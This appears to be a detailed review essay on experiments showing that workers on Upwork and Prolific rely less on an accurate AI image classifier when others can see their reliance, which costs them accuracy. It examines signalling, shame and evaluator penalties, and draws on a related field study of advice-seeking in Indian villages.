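Luck also affects who counts as successful. Beating 85% on 50 images takes at least 43 right answers, and a worker whose long-run accuracy is 80% will manage that about 19% of the time. Average accuracy is a much better measure of visibility's effect because it doesn't depend on whether each worker passed a cutoff.

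### How much of the shortfall comes from visibility

A worker who never overrode the AI would match its 85% accuracy. If she scores below 85%, she must have overridden correct answers more often than she corrected wrong ones.

The shortfall was 8.6 points in the Public groups (85 − 76.4) and 5.9 points in the Private group (85 − 79.1). Visibility therefore accounts for 2.7 of the 8.6 points, or 31%, and the other 69% remained when the evaluator could not see reliance. The uncertainty is large, with two standard errors either side of 2.7 spanning 1.1 to 4.3 points, or 13% to 50% of the 8.6-point shortfall.

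An employer in this position could therefore expect to recover about a third of the lost accuracy by hiding workers' reliance on the algorithm from evaluators. Misplaced confidence is an obvious candidate for the rest, but the experiment doesn't show that it explains all of it. Workers whose reliance was hidden may have disliked giving up their own answers, or suspected that BuildingAI would look at their switches anyway.

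Private workers did have some sense of when to trust themselves. They overrode the AI on about 17 of every 100 images and lost an average of 0.34 right answers per override (5.9 / 17.2). If they had picked these cases at random from all their disagreements with the AI, they would have lost 0.62 per override. Public workers lost 0.42 per override, which is worse but still better than random. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges' overrides were no better than random. On Upwork, only the *additional* overrides that visibility caused look random.

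The 85% benchmark is useful because anyone can reach it without judgment, but a higher score is possible. In the Private group, 52.3% of first answers matched the AI's and 55.3% were right, so on at least 3% of images the worker must have been right and the AI wrong. A worker who overrode the AI on exactly those images would be right at least 88% of the time. Measured from 88%, the Public group's shortfall is 11.6 points, and visibility accounts for only 23% of it.

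Nobody could pick out those images perfectly, but people do have some idea of which ones they can identify. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), the study that supplied Almog's images, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people label images and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. They then used a statistical model to combine one person's label with one algorithm's. Adding the person's confidence raised the accuracy of the combination from 76.9% to 81.5% at the milder of the two blur levels that Almog later used, and from 63.6% to 68.6% at the stronger level.

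Still, the best realistic score for the Upwork workers may be only a little above 85%. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a human paired with an algorithm beat both a pair of humans and a pair of algorithms only when the human and the algorithm were about equally accurate. On Upwork, the AI was 30 points more accurate than the average worker.

### Why the lost switches were so costly

In the cutoff model, a worker who expects a penalty gives up the switches that help her least, so her accuracy should fall only a little. But visibility led Public workers to make 4.3 fewer switches and give 2.7 fewer right answers, a loss of 0.63 right answers per lost switch.

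In the Prolific paper, Almog used similar arithmetic to estimate how often the answers that people kept because of visibility were right. If the AI is right 85% of the time in these cases, the workers' own answers would have been right only 0.85 − 0.63 = 22% of the time (Almog's figure for Prolific was 25%). This estimate is rough because the AI is right less often when it disagrees with the worker than it is overall. Still, a worker who knew her answer had about a 22% chance of being right would need a very strong image concern to keep it.

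In the model, a well-calibrated worker never gives up a switch worth more to her than the reliance penalty λ, so an average loss of 0.63 per switch would require a λ of at least 0.63. When workers later scored one another, they applied a λ of about 0.36. With that penalty, workers would give up switches when their confidence was between 49% and 85%. If their confidence is spread evenly over that range, the average loss is half of 0.36, or 0.18 per switch. Giving up 4.3 switches should then have lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

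Part of the gap disappears once we treat a disagreement with the algorithm as evidence against the worker's own answer. A worker who ignores this evidence underestimates how much she gains by switching. With 16 categories and independent errors, a worker who is right 70% of the time gains about 0.37 right answers per switch, but she may think she gains only 0.15. Over the whole range of accuracy from 49% to 85%, the same calculation gives an average gain of 0.42 right answers per switch.

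| How workers give up 4.3 switches per 100 images | Right answers lost per switch | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By the cutoff model, with λ = 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.8 points |
| The same, allowing for what a disagreement reveals | 0.42 | 1.8 points |
| At random | 0.78 | 3.4 points |
| Observed on Upwork | 0.63 | 2.7 points |

The plausible range for the observed loss, 1.1 to 4.3 points, excludes the first row but includes the second and third. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that workers were well calibrated in every respect and expected a penalty of 0.36, though well-calibrated workers might have lost this much if they feared a much larger penalty than they later imposed on others. The results don't show that workers chose at random which switches to give up, because workers who used a cutoff but overlooked what a disagreement reveals could have lost about as much.

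Image concerns would reduce accuracy more if the worker were also overconfident. A worker who overrates herself already rejects the recommendations that would help her only a little, even when nobody is watching. If she also starts to worry about her image, she will reject some that would help her more. For the radiologist whose software was right 80% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 meant one fewer right answer in 100 if she was well calibrated. If she already overrated her accuracy by ten percentage points, the same penalty would mean three fewer, in addition to those she already lost through overconfidence.

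Image concerns and misplaced confidence can therefore make each other worse, which makes it harder to divide the shortfall between them. The 2.7 points are the effect of visibility on these workers, given whatever misjudgments they already had. Training that corrected their confidence might reduce the 5.9 points and also some of the 2.7, even if they worried about their image as much as before. An employer who both trained workers and hid their reliance on the algorithm should not expect the total benefit to equal the sum of the separate benefits.

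Workers who were trying to switch less may also not have thought much about which switches to give up. Someone who feels she has changed too many answers lately may keep the next one whatever it is. Almog could have checked this by asking for a confidence rating with each first answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did. If workers use a cutoff, visibility should mostly reduce switching on images where they are moderately sure. If they are only trying to keep their count down, visibility should reduce switching about equally on all images, including those where they are almost guessing.

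## Separating fear for one's career from embarrassment

A worker who plays down her reliance on AI may be protecting her chance of promotion, or she may just hate being thought unable to do the job alone. Economists call the first kind of image concern *instrumental*, because she wants a good opinion for what it brings her. They call the second *non-instrumental*, because she wants a good opinion for its own sake or wants to avoid embarrassment. The Upwork workers could gain a second job from the evaluator's good opinion, so their behaviour doesn't show whether embarrassment alone would have been enough to cause it.

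The distinction matters because a firm decides what its evaluations reward but can't decide how people feel about being watched. Take the worker whose score rises by *A* for each right answer and falls by *B* for each switch. Suppose each point of the score is worth *v* dollars to her, and she would pay *h* dollars to avoid the discomfort of one visible switch. Switching then changes her payoff by

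*v*[*A*(κ − *p*) − *B*] − *h*

so her cutoff is κ − *B*/*A* − *h*/(*vA*).

Imagine that the radiologist's software is right 80% of the time and that a right answer is worth $1 to her. Each time others see her switch to the software's answer, she loses 10 cents through her evaluation and feels discomfort that is as bad as losing another 10 cents. She therefore follows the software only when she is at most 60% sure of her own answer. If the hospital stops penalizing reliance in her evaluation, and she believes it, her cutoff rises to 70%, still below the software's 80% accuracy. The hospital could close the remaining gap by hiding her reliance from others. Raising the stakes for accuracy would only narrow the gap. At $2 per right answer, her cutoff would be 75% because of the discomfort.

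### A stranger, one meeting and pay for accuracy

To isolate embarrassment, an experiment needs an observer whose opinion can't affect the participant's income. In Almog's Prolific experiment, the observer was a stranger whom participants would meet once, after they had finished. The 220 participants, all US residents, received $7 for labelling 50 blurred images. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer to one randomly chosen image was right, so each right answer was worth 10 cents on average, whether or not it came from the AI.

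Everyone would learn the result on a one- to two-minute Zoom call, with camera and sound on, and would only have to listen. For the 110 people in the treatment group, the caller would also compare their AI reliance with the average. The instructions showed this group an example of the screen the caller would share.

Almog chose a video call over a personal message because people might suspect that software had written the message. A university laboratory would also have provided a real observer, but students often return to the same one and may care what its staff think of them next time. On Zoom, participants replaced their names with their Prolific IDs, and Almog hosted every call from a script.

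This removes most, though perhaps not all, of the career motive. About 85% of participants had at least 100 approved studies on Prolific, so some may have worried that a displeased researcher would withhold approval or not invite them again, although the instructions described the $7 as guaranteed.

### Lower reliance without a career motive

| Outcome | Control | AI use reviewed | Difference | Standard error |
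|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, as a share of all images | 44.0% | 39.5% | −4.5 | 2.1 |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 78.7% | 71.8% | −6.9 | 2.6 |
| First answers right | 46.8% | 47.3% | +0.5 | 1.8 |
| Final answers right | 80.9% | 78.2% | −2.7 | 1.1 |

Almog had predicted the falls in reliance and final accuracy before running the experiment. Both are a little over two standard errors from zero, so the evidence is good but less solid than on Upwork. The true fall in reliance could plausibly be between 0.3 and 8.7 points. Participants in the two groups disagreed with the AI about equally often (56% and 55% of images), so the main change was that they became less willing to switch to its answer. This reluctance lasted throughout the 50 images and was not limited to those right after participants read about the call or right before it.

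Participants in the treatment group gave an average of 1.35 fewer right answers over the 50 images, which cost them only about 14 cents each in expected bonus. People were willing to give up some accuracy to look better to a stranger, but the experiment doesn't show that they would give up much. As on Upwork, we can't tell from the data whether everyone changed a little or a few participants gave up a lot more than 14 cents while the rest gave up nothing.

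Before the call, 42 of the 110 people in the treatment group agreed that they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of 110 in the control group. The review therefore seems to have made people uneasy, as the embarrassment explanation requires. It's harder to show that the unease made them switch less. Unease may have reduced switching, but people who had switched a lot also had more to feel uncomfortable about, so the two effects could cancel out when comparing uncomfortable participants with the rest.

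Participants also rated their own use of the AI. In the control group, 55 strongly agreed that they had made good use of it, compared with 38 in the treatment group. Almog suggests that participants knew they were holding back. They may also have rated themselves more modestly because someone was about to assess them.

Eight people finished the task but missed the call, five in the treatment group and three in the control group. Their absence could hardly have produced the result, since the analysis includes all 220 participants' answers. Selection at the start is a bigger issue, because the advertisement said that the study required a video call, which probably put off people who dislike being on camera. Almog argues that the effect might therefore be larger among people in general.

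The larger response among non-white participants is the least certain result. Almog's estimates imply the following rates of reliance:

| | Control | AI use reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 41.5% | 40.7% |
| Non-white participants | 47.7% | 37.3% |

Most of the difference between the two responses comes from the control group, where non-white participants relied on the AI *more* than white participants did. That group had only about 44 non-white people, so some unusually keen AI users among them could make the effect of the review look larger than it is. Almog also reports that Asian participants went from the highest reliance of any ethnic group to the lowest, but this is based on even fewer people. The result is exploratory and did not reappear on Upwork. It is a reason to run a larger study with video calls, but it is too weak to support the paper's warning that image concerns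 may worsen inequality at work.

### Did participants do what they thought the researcher wanted?

Almog follows Zizzo (2010) in distinguishing two kinds of experimenter demand effect. Participants may work out from the instructions what they are supposed to do, or feel pressure from the researcher as an authority figure.

Almog responds to the worry about instructions by saying that each participant saw only one version, as on Upwork, and that the language was neutral. But this didn't hide the study's subject. People in the treatment group read that a researcher would "assess" their AI use, which suggests there is a right amount. Still, they had little reason to conclude that the right amount was low, since a study that offers people AI help and says it is 85% accurate could just as easily seem designed to encourage its use.

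Almog doesn't regard pressure from an authority figure as a flaw, because workers also care what their bosses think, and the experiment was meant to study this. That is a fair reply if participants wanted the caller to think well of them. It works less well for participants who switched less often only to help the researcher get the expected result, since they may not have been worried about their image.

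Almog cites de Quidt and colleagues (2018), who found only modest demand effects in typical online experiments, but a compulsory video call with the researcher is not typical. The Upwork experiment is more reassuring because workers took what looked like an ordinary job from an ordinary firm, so they had no researcher to please. They still switched less when someone could see it. They may have tried to please their employer, but employees do that in real jobs too.

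To test directly whether a desire to please explains a fall of 4.5 points, researchers could tell some participants that they expect people to switch less when someone reviews their AI use, and tell others the opposite. If these hints barely changed behaviour, that explanation would be unlikely.

### Asking for advice in Indian villages

People may dislike being seen to need help for different reasons, even when their careers aren't at stake. Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, separated two of these reasons in a field experiment that didn't involve AI. *Signalling* concerns arise when asking for help would lower someone's opinion of you. *Shame*, as they use the word, is reluctance to deal with someone whose opinion of you is already low. A pupil may keep quiet so that the teacher won't find out he is lost. Even if the teacher already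 knows, the pupil may find it painful to ask.

In their model, asking for advice changes a person's payoff by

*V* + [φ(*b*₁) − φ(*b*₀)] + ψ(*b*₁)

*V* is the value of the advice minus the trouble of getting it. *b*₁ is the probability the adviser assigns to the person being able if the person asks, and *b*₀ is the probability the adviser assigns if the person doesn't. The part in square brackets is signalling, which depends on how much asking changes the adviser's opinion. The last term, ψ(*b*₁), is shame, which depends only on what the adviser thinks during the conversation. If the adviser already knows the person has low ability, *b*₁ equals *b*₀ and signalling disappears, but shame is at its strongest.

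The experiment took place in 70 villages in Karnataka, India, with 1,247 pairs of villagers. On the third day, one member of each pair, the seeker, guessed which of two boxes held a prize worth more than a day's wage on average. Seekers had one to five clues of their own, each correct 55% of the time. They could give these up and visit the other member of the pair, the adviser, to collect a voucher for four to eight clues.

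Everyone had already taken a short reasoning test. The researchers then randomly varied two rules from village to village:

- A seeker's own clues depended either on luck or on the test score. Where they depended on the score, needing more clues suggested a low score.
- The researchers either kept the seeker's score private or told the adviser immediately, whether or not the seeker came to ask.

The main results cover 452 seekers with low scores and few clues. The table shows how many of them chose to visit the adviser, adjusted for test scores and numbers of clues.

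| | Score kept private | Adviser told the score |
|---|---|---|
| Clues depend on luck | 20.9% | 7.3% |
| Clues depend on score | 9.4% | 18.2% |

When scores were private, making clues depend on the score reduced asking by 11.5 percentage points (standard error 5.5). This is the combined effect of signalling and shame, because a visit lowered the adviser's opinion of the seeker. When clues depended on luck, telling the adviser the score reduced asking by 13.6 points (standard error 7.7). Signalling can't explain this second fall, because the adviser already knew the score and a visit revealed only bad luck with the clues, so the fall is the estimate of shame. It is a little less than two standard errors from zero.

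The estimate for shame alone is larger than the one for shame and signalling together. Chandrasekhar and colleagues still conclude that signalling dominates, because the adviser's opinion of the seeker fell much further in the shame-only case. Where clues depended on private scores, 12.9% of low scorers asked, compared with 7.9% of high scorers. An adviser who initially saw a 53% chance that the seeker was a high scorer should lower that to 41% after a visit. Telling the adviser that the seeker had a low score reduced the chance to zero. For an equal fall in the adviser's opinion, the researchers estimate that signalling matters about 7.6 times as much as shame.

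That ratio is much less certain than the finding that people ask less when asking reflects on their ability. The estimated weight on signalling is 0.64, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.59. The estimated weight on shame is 0.08, with a range that includes zero. The weights also look too small, because in the paper's formula they would reduce the probability of asking by less than two percentage points, far less than the falls in the table. The ratio may still be right if the published weights are on a different scale.

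The bottom right cell of the table is also hard to explain. Advisers in that cell knew that the seeker had a low score, so shame should have kept seekers from asking, but they asked almost as often as when clues depended on luck and scores were private. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that not asking looks proud when the adviser knows the seeker needs help. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and describe it as tentative.

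The adviser's relationship to the person asking may matter too. The researchers estimate that signalling matters more than shame between strangers, but less between friends or members of the same caste. Friends already have a good idea of each other's ability, so asking reveals less, but a friend's low opinion may hurt more. These estimates come from small groups and are imprecise. If they are right, experiments with strangers, including both of Almog's, could miss much of the discomfort of relying on AI in front of a supervisor who has known the worker for years.

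The two motives also call for different remedies. If only people with low ability ask, asking looks bad and everyone else avoids it, so the signalling problem can sustain itself. A temporary reward for asking could break this pattern, because asking reveals little about anyone once many people do it. Shame doesn't depend on what asking reveals, so reducing it may require a change in social norms. Making everyone's ability public would end the signalling problem but could make shame worse.

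### Why similar effects do not mean equally strong motives

The distinction between signalling and shame is not the same as the one between fear for one's career and embarrassment. In Chandrasekhar and colleagues' model, a good reputation may bring material opportunities or may simply be pleasant to have. People can therefore signal without expecting any material benefit, and the dominance of signalling in the villages doesn't show that people there were mainly worried about money. Someone on Prolific who switched less to impress a caller she would never meet again was signalling without any career motive.

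| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | Motives that could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork: public or private | Whether the HR specialist sees reliance | Task, evaluator, number of second jobs | Career, embarrassment |
| Prolific: reviewed or not | Whether the caller reviews reliance | Task, video call, pay for accuracy | A stranger's good opinion, embarrassment during the call |
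| Villages, score private: clues by score or luck | Whether needing clues reflects ability | Seeker's score, number of clues | Signalling for gain or for esteem, shame |
| Villages, clues by luck: score revealed or private | Whether the adviser already knows the score | Seeker's score, number of clues | Shame |

The villagers could also avoid an awkward meeting by not asking. Participants on Prolific had to take the call or lose their bonus. The caller would review their use of AI, so they could make the call less awkward only by using it less. The experiment therefore can't show whether they dreaded the two-minute call itself or cared what the caller would think afterwards.

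Visibility lowered reliance by 4.3 points on Upwork and by 4.5 on Prolific. These similar effects don't establish that embarrassment is about as powerful as fear for one's career, or that it explains the whole Upwork effect.

The Upwork comparison doesn't isolate the career motive, because workers may also have felt embarrassed about what the specialist would see. Subtracting the Prolific effect wouldn't isolate it either. An anonymous profile is probably less embarrassing than a live conversation about one's AI use, so embarrassment may have contributed much less to the Upwork effect than to the Prolific one. A harsher caller or a better second job might have changed either result.

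The experiments also differed in how much people stood to lose by trying to look good. A wrong answer on Prolific cost 10 cents on average, so even mild discomfort could outweigh it. Upwork workers didn't know how much a wrong answer would reduce their chance of a $20 job. In the villages, Chandrasekhar and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with 134 low scorers for whom advice was worth nearly a day's wage. The share who asked for it still fell by 9.3 percentage points from 20%, which suggests that image concerns can persist when the stakes are higher. But the standard error was 6.2 points, so the drop could be due to chance, and the villagers may have had material reasons to protect their reputations.

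Reliance can fall by the same amount in two groups even when the penalties differ. In the cutoff model, a penalty affects only the answers on which the worker's confidence is between κ − λ and κ. A small λ can therefore remove as many switches in a group that is moderately sure of many answers as a large λ does in a group that is nearly always either certain or guessing. The Prolific and Upwork groups did differ, since participants whose reliance was private switched on 44% of images on Prolific and 30.5% on Upwork.

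The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects are equal. The difference between them is 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so the true effects could differ by as much as 5 points in either direction.

Comparing the motives properly would require randomly assigning workers from one pool to three conditions: nobody sees how much they rely on the algorithm, a specialist with no say over rehiring sees it, or the specialist who decides on rehiring sees it. If reliance varies as much as it did on Upwork, detecting a two-point difference between any two conditions would require about 770 workers in each.

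## Finding out what workers think their reliance reveals

Workers who switch less often when an evaluator can see it presumably expect switching to make a bad impression, but the number of switches doesn't show what that impression is. A radiologist who usually follows her software might worry that her supervisor will think she is lazy, can't read scans, or doesn't trust her own opinion. Telling the supervisor how long she spends on each scan might help if she fears looking lazy, but not if she fears looking unsure of herself.

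### Why not just ask?

Workers may not know what they fear about relying on AI, since people are often wrong even about how they use it, which should be easier to notice than why they avoid it. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), only 12 of 52 people who shared their chat histories had correctly named the way they used language models most often. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of people given that task used it.

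Workers may also know what they think but not want to say it. Researchers call the tendency to give answers that make a good impression *social desirability bias*. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three motives: people may fear material consequences, fear what others will think, or not want to admit something to themselves. Promising anonymity does not address the last motive. The bias can be large. In one study the paper reviews, 85% of tax evaders in a sample of Ugandan businesses did not admit to evading tax.

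Students also seem to understate their use of AI. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked students about their own use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. In a follow-up survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and worries about seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, and the researchers had no records of actual use to check. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas adds that people may exaggerate their use in workplaces that encourage AI. So researchers can't correct workers' answers by assuming that they understate their reliance.

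Even workers who answer honestly may not separate one fear from another. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, found that employees expected that getting help from AI would make them look less competent, less diligent and lazier, all at once. Almog had the same difficulty in a survey before the Upwork experiment. Asked to explain in their own words why workers might fear being seen to use AI, people typically mentioned effort, skill or confidence in one's judgment, and often mixed them together.

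### Choosing a sentence for a public profile

Almog therefore gave the Upwork workers a choice that didn't require them to admit any fear. Workers learned of the choice only after they had finished the 50 images, so it can't have affected how they did the task.

1. BuildingAI told all workers that it usually leaves public feedback for the people it hires, to inform future employers on Upwork. The feedback would describe the job as image categorization with AI assistance.
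2. In the two Public groups, whose reliance the HR specialist would see, workers read that the feedback would also mention whether they had relied on the AI more or less than the average worker. BuildingAI reminded them that heavy reliance might concern future employers, and that a well-chosen sentence could help if the feedback identified them as high AI users.
3. Each worker chose one of three sentences to go at the end: "You are a hard worker and put in strong effort", "You are highly skilled and capable in these tasks" or "You have confidence in your own judgment".

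Freelancers on Upwork depend on their profiles to get work, so they have a reason to choose the sentence they think will help them most. Choosing at random, or to please a researcher, would leave them with a less useful line on a public profile. Almog therefore calls the method incentive-compatible. But researchers still have to infer what workers fear from the sentence they choose as most useful.

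| Sentence chosen | Private | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% | −8.6 |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% | −5.3 |
| Confidence in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% | +13.9 |

The share choosing confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. With groups of this size, the 13.9-point difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Almog concludes workers fear that visible reliance on AI signals a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

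The falls in the shares choosing effort and skill are less certain, since each is less than two standard errors from zero. But among workers who did not choose the judgment sentence, the split between the two hardly changed, with 65% choosing effort in the Private group and 66% in the Public groups. So whatever made the judgment sentence more attractive seems to have drawn workers from effort and skill roughly in proportion to their shares.

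### Does the most popular sentence show the biggest fear?

Effort was still by far the most common choice in the Public groups, but it was even more popular in the Private group, where the feedback would not mention how much the worker had relied on AI. Its popularity therefore doesn't show that workers mainly feared looking lazy. Almog points out that employers find it hard to monitor remote workers, and that a reputation for hard work is useful in almost any job. Comparing the groups removes this general appeal, so the shift in choices between them is more informative than the ranking of choices within a group.

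The comparison can still miss fears about effort, because each worker could choose only one sentence. Suppose two workers rate how useful each sentence would be to them:

| | Effort | Skill | Judgment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, AI use not mentioned | 9 | 6 | 5 | Effort |
| Carla, AI use mentioned | 12 | 6 | 7 | Effort |
| Dan, AI use not mentioned | 7 | 6 | 6 | Effort |
| Dan, AI use mentioned | 8 | 6 | 9 | Judgment |

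Mentioning AI use makes Carla worry most about looking lazy, but she would have chosen the effort sentence anyway, so the results don't reveal her worry as they do Dan's worry about his judgment. More than half of workers preferred the effort sentence even without the disclosure, so the method is much better at detecting worries like Dan's than worries like Carla's. Carla can't be typical, however, because if most workers had reacted as she did, some who would otherwise have chosen skill or judgment should have moved to effort, raising its share.

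### What else could have caused the shift?

The most serious problem is the reminder, shown only to the Public groups, that heavy reliance might concern future employers. Workers learned from it that there was something to worry about and that their sentence could help. The reminder doesn't seem to have named a trait, so it can't by itself explain why workers moved towards judgment in particular. But it gave the Public groups a reason to look for a sentence that would address a concern about AI, while the Private group just chose the one they most wanted on their profile. Expressing confidence in one's own judgment is the obvious way to address a concern about following recommendations, and a worker could see that without sharing the concern.

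Bursztyn and colleagues warn about this kind of distortion, which arises when a treatment changes which answer people think is desirable. Almog took more care to avoid it in the Prolific experiment, where the instructions described the review of AI use in neutral language.

The groups also had different experiences before they chose. Public workers had just labelled 50 images knowing that a specialist would see their switches, so they may have been thinking about how reliance looks even without the new disclosure. They had also kept their own answer in 44% of disagreements, compared with 36% in the Private group, so the sentence about confidence described them slightly better. That difference seems too small to double the share of workers who chose the sentence, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the feedback.

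Some workers may have chosen the judgment sentence out of pride. A worker who had rarely followed the AI could expect the feedback to report below-average reliance. Together with "You have confidence in your own judgment," that would make her look independent. A heavy user might choose the same sentence out of fear, to cover up a weakness. The shift should be largest among workers who relied on the AI most if they acted mainly out of fear, and among those who relied on it least if they acted mainly out of pride. Almog recorded every worker's reliance and could compare the two groups, but the comparison would be imperfect because visibility changed how much people relied on the AI.

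A worker may also avoid the sentence that addresses her main fear. If she thinks employers won't believe that a heavy AI user works hard, claiming to be a hard worker may seem pointless or may draw attention to the problem. She may also fear something that none of the three sentences covers, such as seeming dishonest or easy to replace.

The results therefore support the claim that more workers wanted to advertise confidence in their judgment after the whole treatment, which combined visible reliance, the planned disclosure and the reminder. They don't reveal any one worker's motive. In the Private group, 11.9% chose the judgment sentence without any of this, so up to 46% of the Public workers who chose it (11.9 / 25.8) may have wanted it all along.

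### Asking directly after all

In a later questionnaire, Almog asked 283 workers to rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to signal effort, skill and confidence in their judgment to employers on Upwork. The workers rated each trait first in general and then for tasks involving AI. In general, they rated effort highest, then skill, then confidence. For tasks involving AI, the order reversed, with confidence first.

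The ratings avoid one weakness of the feedback choice, because a worker could give all three traits a 10 instead of having to pick one. They also suggest why the sentence about effort remained the most popular. Every future employer can read a freelancer's feedback, including those whose jobs don't involve AI, so workers may have chosen a sentence with their whole career in mind, not only AI work. But Almog's claim that workers consider judgment more important than effort or skill in AI-assisted work depends on the questionnaire, because nearly twice as many Public workers chose effort as judgment in the feedback choice.

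The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it first appears, because most respondents had already been through the treatment. In the November 2025 version of Almog's paper, only 42 of the returning workers came from the Private group. The other 241 respondents (85%) had already read a reminder that heavy reliance might concern employers, and 93 of them had also just scored other workers' profiles, which listed AI reliance. Everyone answered the general question before the one about AI, which may have suggested that the answers ought to differ. Respondents were not paid for answering truthfully. Separate ratings for the 42 Private workers would be useful because they had not read the reminder, though so few answers could reveal only a large difference.

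Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good Upwork records did not make them rely on the AI more, as it should have if they had mainly feared looking like unreliable workers in general. In the questionnaire, they often said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. That suggests they saw using less AI as a sign of quality, but people can also make up a plausible reason afterwards for something they did without much thought.

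### The disclosure that never appeared

BuildingAI never published the information about AI reliance. Northwestern University's research ethics committee was concerned that the information could harm workers, so Almog used a follow-up question to ask the Public groups whether they wanted it in their feedback, and promised to remove it for everyone if anyone objected. About 30% of them objected.

This doesn't invalidate the result if workers expected the disclosure when they chose their sentence. Had they known the rule, they should have expected the information to be withheld. Even if each worker had only a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that all 299 would agree is about 5%.

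The objections are arguably more direct evidence of discomfort than the choice of sentence, because these workers asked an employer to withhold information about them. But the objections don't show what the workers feared the information would reveal, and some may have disliked any comparison with other workers on a public profile. The other 70% didn't object, although they could have done so without giving anything up. Perhaps they expected a flattering comparison, or didn't much care.

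### A better version of the test

A repeat could separate the parts of the treatment by randomly giving workers one of four versions of the feedback, regardless of whether the evaluator had seen their reliance during the task:

| What the feedback mentions | Reminder about concerns | Comparison with the row above shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | No | |
| The task and the worker's speed relative to average | No | Publishing any comparison |
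| The task and AI reliance relative to average | No | Publishing AI reliance instead of speed |
| The task and AI reliance relative to average | Yes | The reminder |

If the judgment sentence became more popular in the third version, the reminder could not be the reason. But the experiment would need many more workers, about 550 per version, to detect a reminder effect half as large as the original 13.9-point shift.

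Telling workers whether they were above or below average before they chose would help separate fear from pride. The list of sentences should also be longer, with additions such as "You learn new tools quickly". Workers could rank all the sentences, with higher-ranked ones more likely to appear in the feedback. This would give them a reason to rank honestly, and comparing the groups could reveal changes below first place, such as the judgment sentence rising from third to second among workers like Carla. Her greater worry about looking lazy would still not show, because she would rank the effort sentence first either way.

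The researchers could avoid lasting harm by sending the feedback privately to a few real employers, who would use it to choose someone for a small paid job. The choice of sentence would still affect workers' chances of getting work, but nothing about their reliance on AI would stay on their profiles.

The researchers could also measure workers' beliefs more directly by asking them to guess how many of 100 employers would consider a heavy AI user lazy, how many would consider the person unskilled, and how many would consider the person unsure of their own judgment. They could then pay workers for guesses close to employers' actual answers. A worker who guessed 60, 20 and 70 would expect employers to doubt a heavy user's effort and confidence, and she couldn't report both beliefs by choosing one sentence.

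## Checking whether observers really mark down people who rely on AI

The Upwork workers behaved as if the HR specialist would mark them down for following the AI, but they may have been wrong. Fear of a penalty reduces accuracy just as much whether or not the penalty is real, but the remedies differ. If evaluators don't mind reliance, an employer can tell workers so. Almog mentions a study by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) of men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Simple information can correct a mistake like that. If evaluators do penalize reliance, telling workers what evaluators think would only confirm their fears.

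### Workers in the evaluator's seat

Almog tested this by having workers judge one another. The 93 workers from the two Public groups who came back for the second job first scored 20 real profiles of other returning workers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each profile gave only the person's accuracy and AI reliance in the first job. Accuracy was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and reliance ranged from 10% to 60%.

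All the returning workers then labelled ten more images with the AI's help. Almog paired each evaluator with one of the people they had scored, with higher-ranked people more likely to be chosen. Evaluators earned 25 cents for each correct answer, whether their own or their partner's, so their only financial incentive when ranking people was to favour those they expected to be most accurate in this later task.

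On average, a profile's score rose by 1 point for each additional percentage point of accuracy and fell by 0.36 points (standard error 0.04) for each additional percentage point of reliance. Three extra switches therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. By these averages, a worker with 80% accuracy and 20% reliance would score slightly higher than one with 90% accuracy and 50% reliance. The profile rankings imply nearly the same penalty for reliance, 0.33.

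The penalty was also widespread. Almog estimated the effect of reliance separately for each of the 93 evaluators. The effect was statistically significant at the 10% level for 70 of them, and 69 of those 70 gave lower scores for more reliance. If nobody had cared about reliance, chance would have produced about nine significant effects, split roughly evenly between penalties and rewards. The other 23 evaluators may not have cared, or their penalty may have been too small to detect from 20 scores each.

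Almog concludes that workers expected the specialist to judge them as they would judge others. That is plausible, but all of these evaluators had already worked under observation and read the reminder about heavy reliance, so some of the 0.36 may reflect an attitude they picked up from the experiment. Workers from the Private group would have made a useful comparison, but Almog didn't ask them to score anyone because suddenly seeing reliance figures would have seemed unnatural to them. Showing evaluators only two numbers may also have added to the penalty, since they may have assumed that both should count.

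Almog doesn't report whether the HR specialist, whose opinion the workers had reason to fear, applied a penalty. The specialist scored everyone in the Public groups, so the same calculation on those scores would show whether there was one. One specialist can't represent the whole profession, but the result would show whether these workers were right to expect a penalty.

### Is the penalty a mistake?

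Evaluators can mark down reliance without being prejudiced. The standard errors in Almog's results imply that luck accounts for roughly half of the variation in workers' first-job accuracy, so reliance could help predict how well they would do next time. In Weitzner's model, for example, low reliance is a sign of skill.

On Upwork, however, high reliance could be a good sign or a bad one. The table shows this with four invented workers who use the same 85% accurate AI. Each loses 0.34 right answers per override, which is the Private group's average.

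| Worker | Disagrees with the AI | Switches after a disagreement | AI reliance | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good first guesses | 30% | 64% | 19% | 81% |
| Poor first guesses | 60% | 64% | 38% | 78% |
| Reluctant to follow the AI | 48% | 40% | 19% | 75% |
| Willing to follow the AI | 48% | 80% | 38% | 82% |

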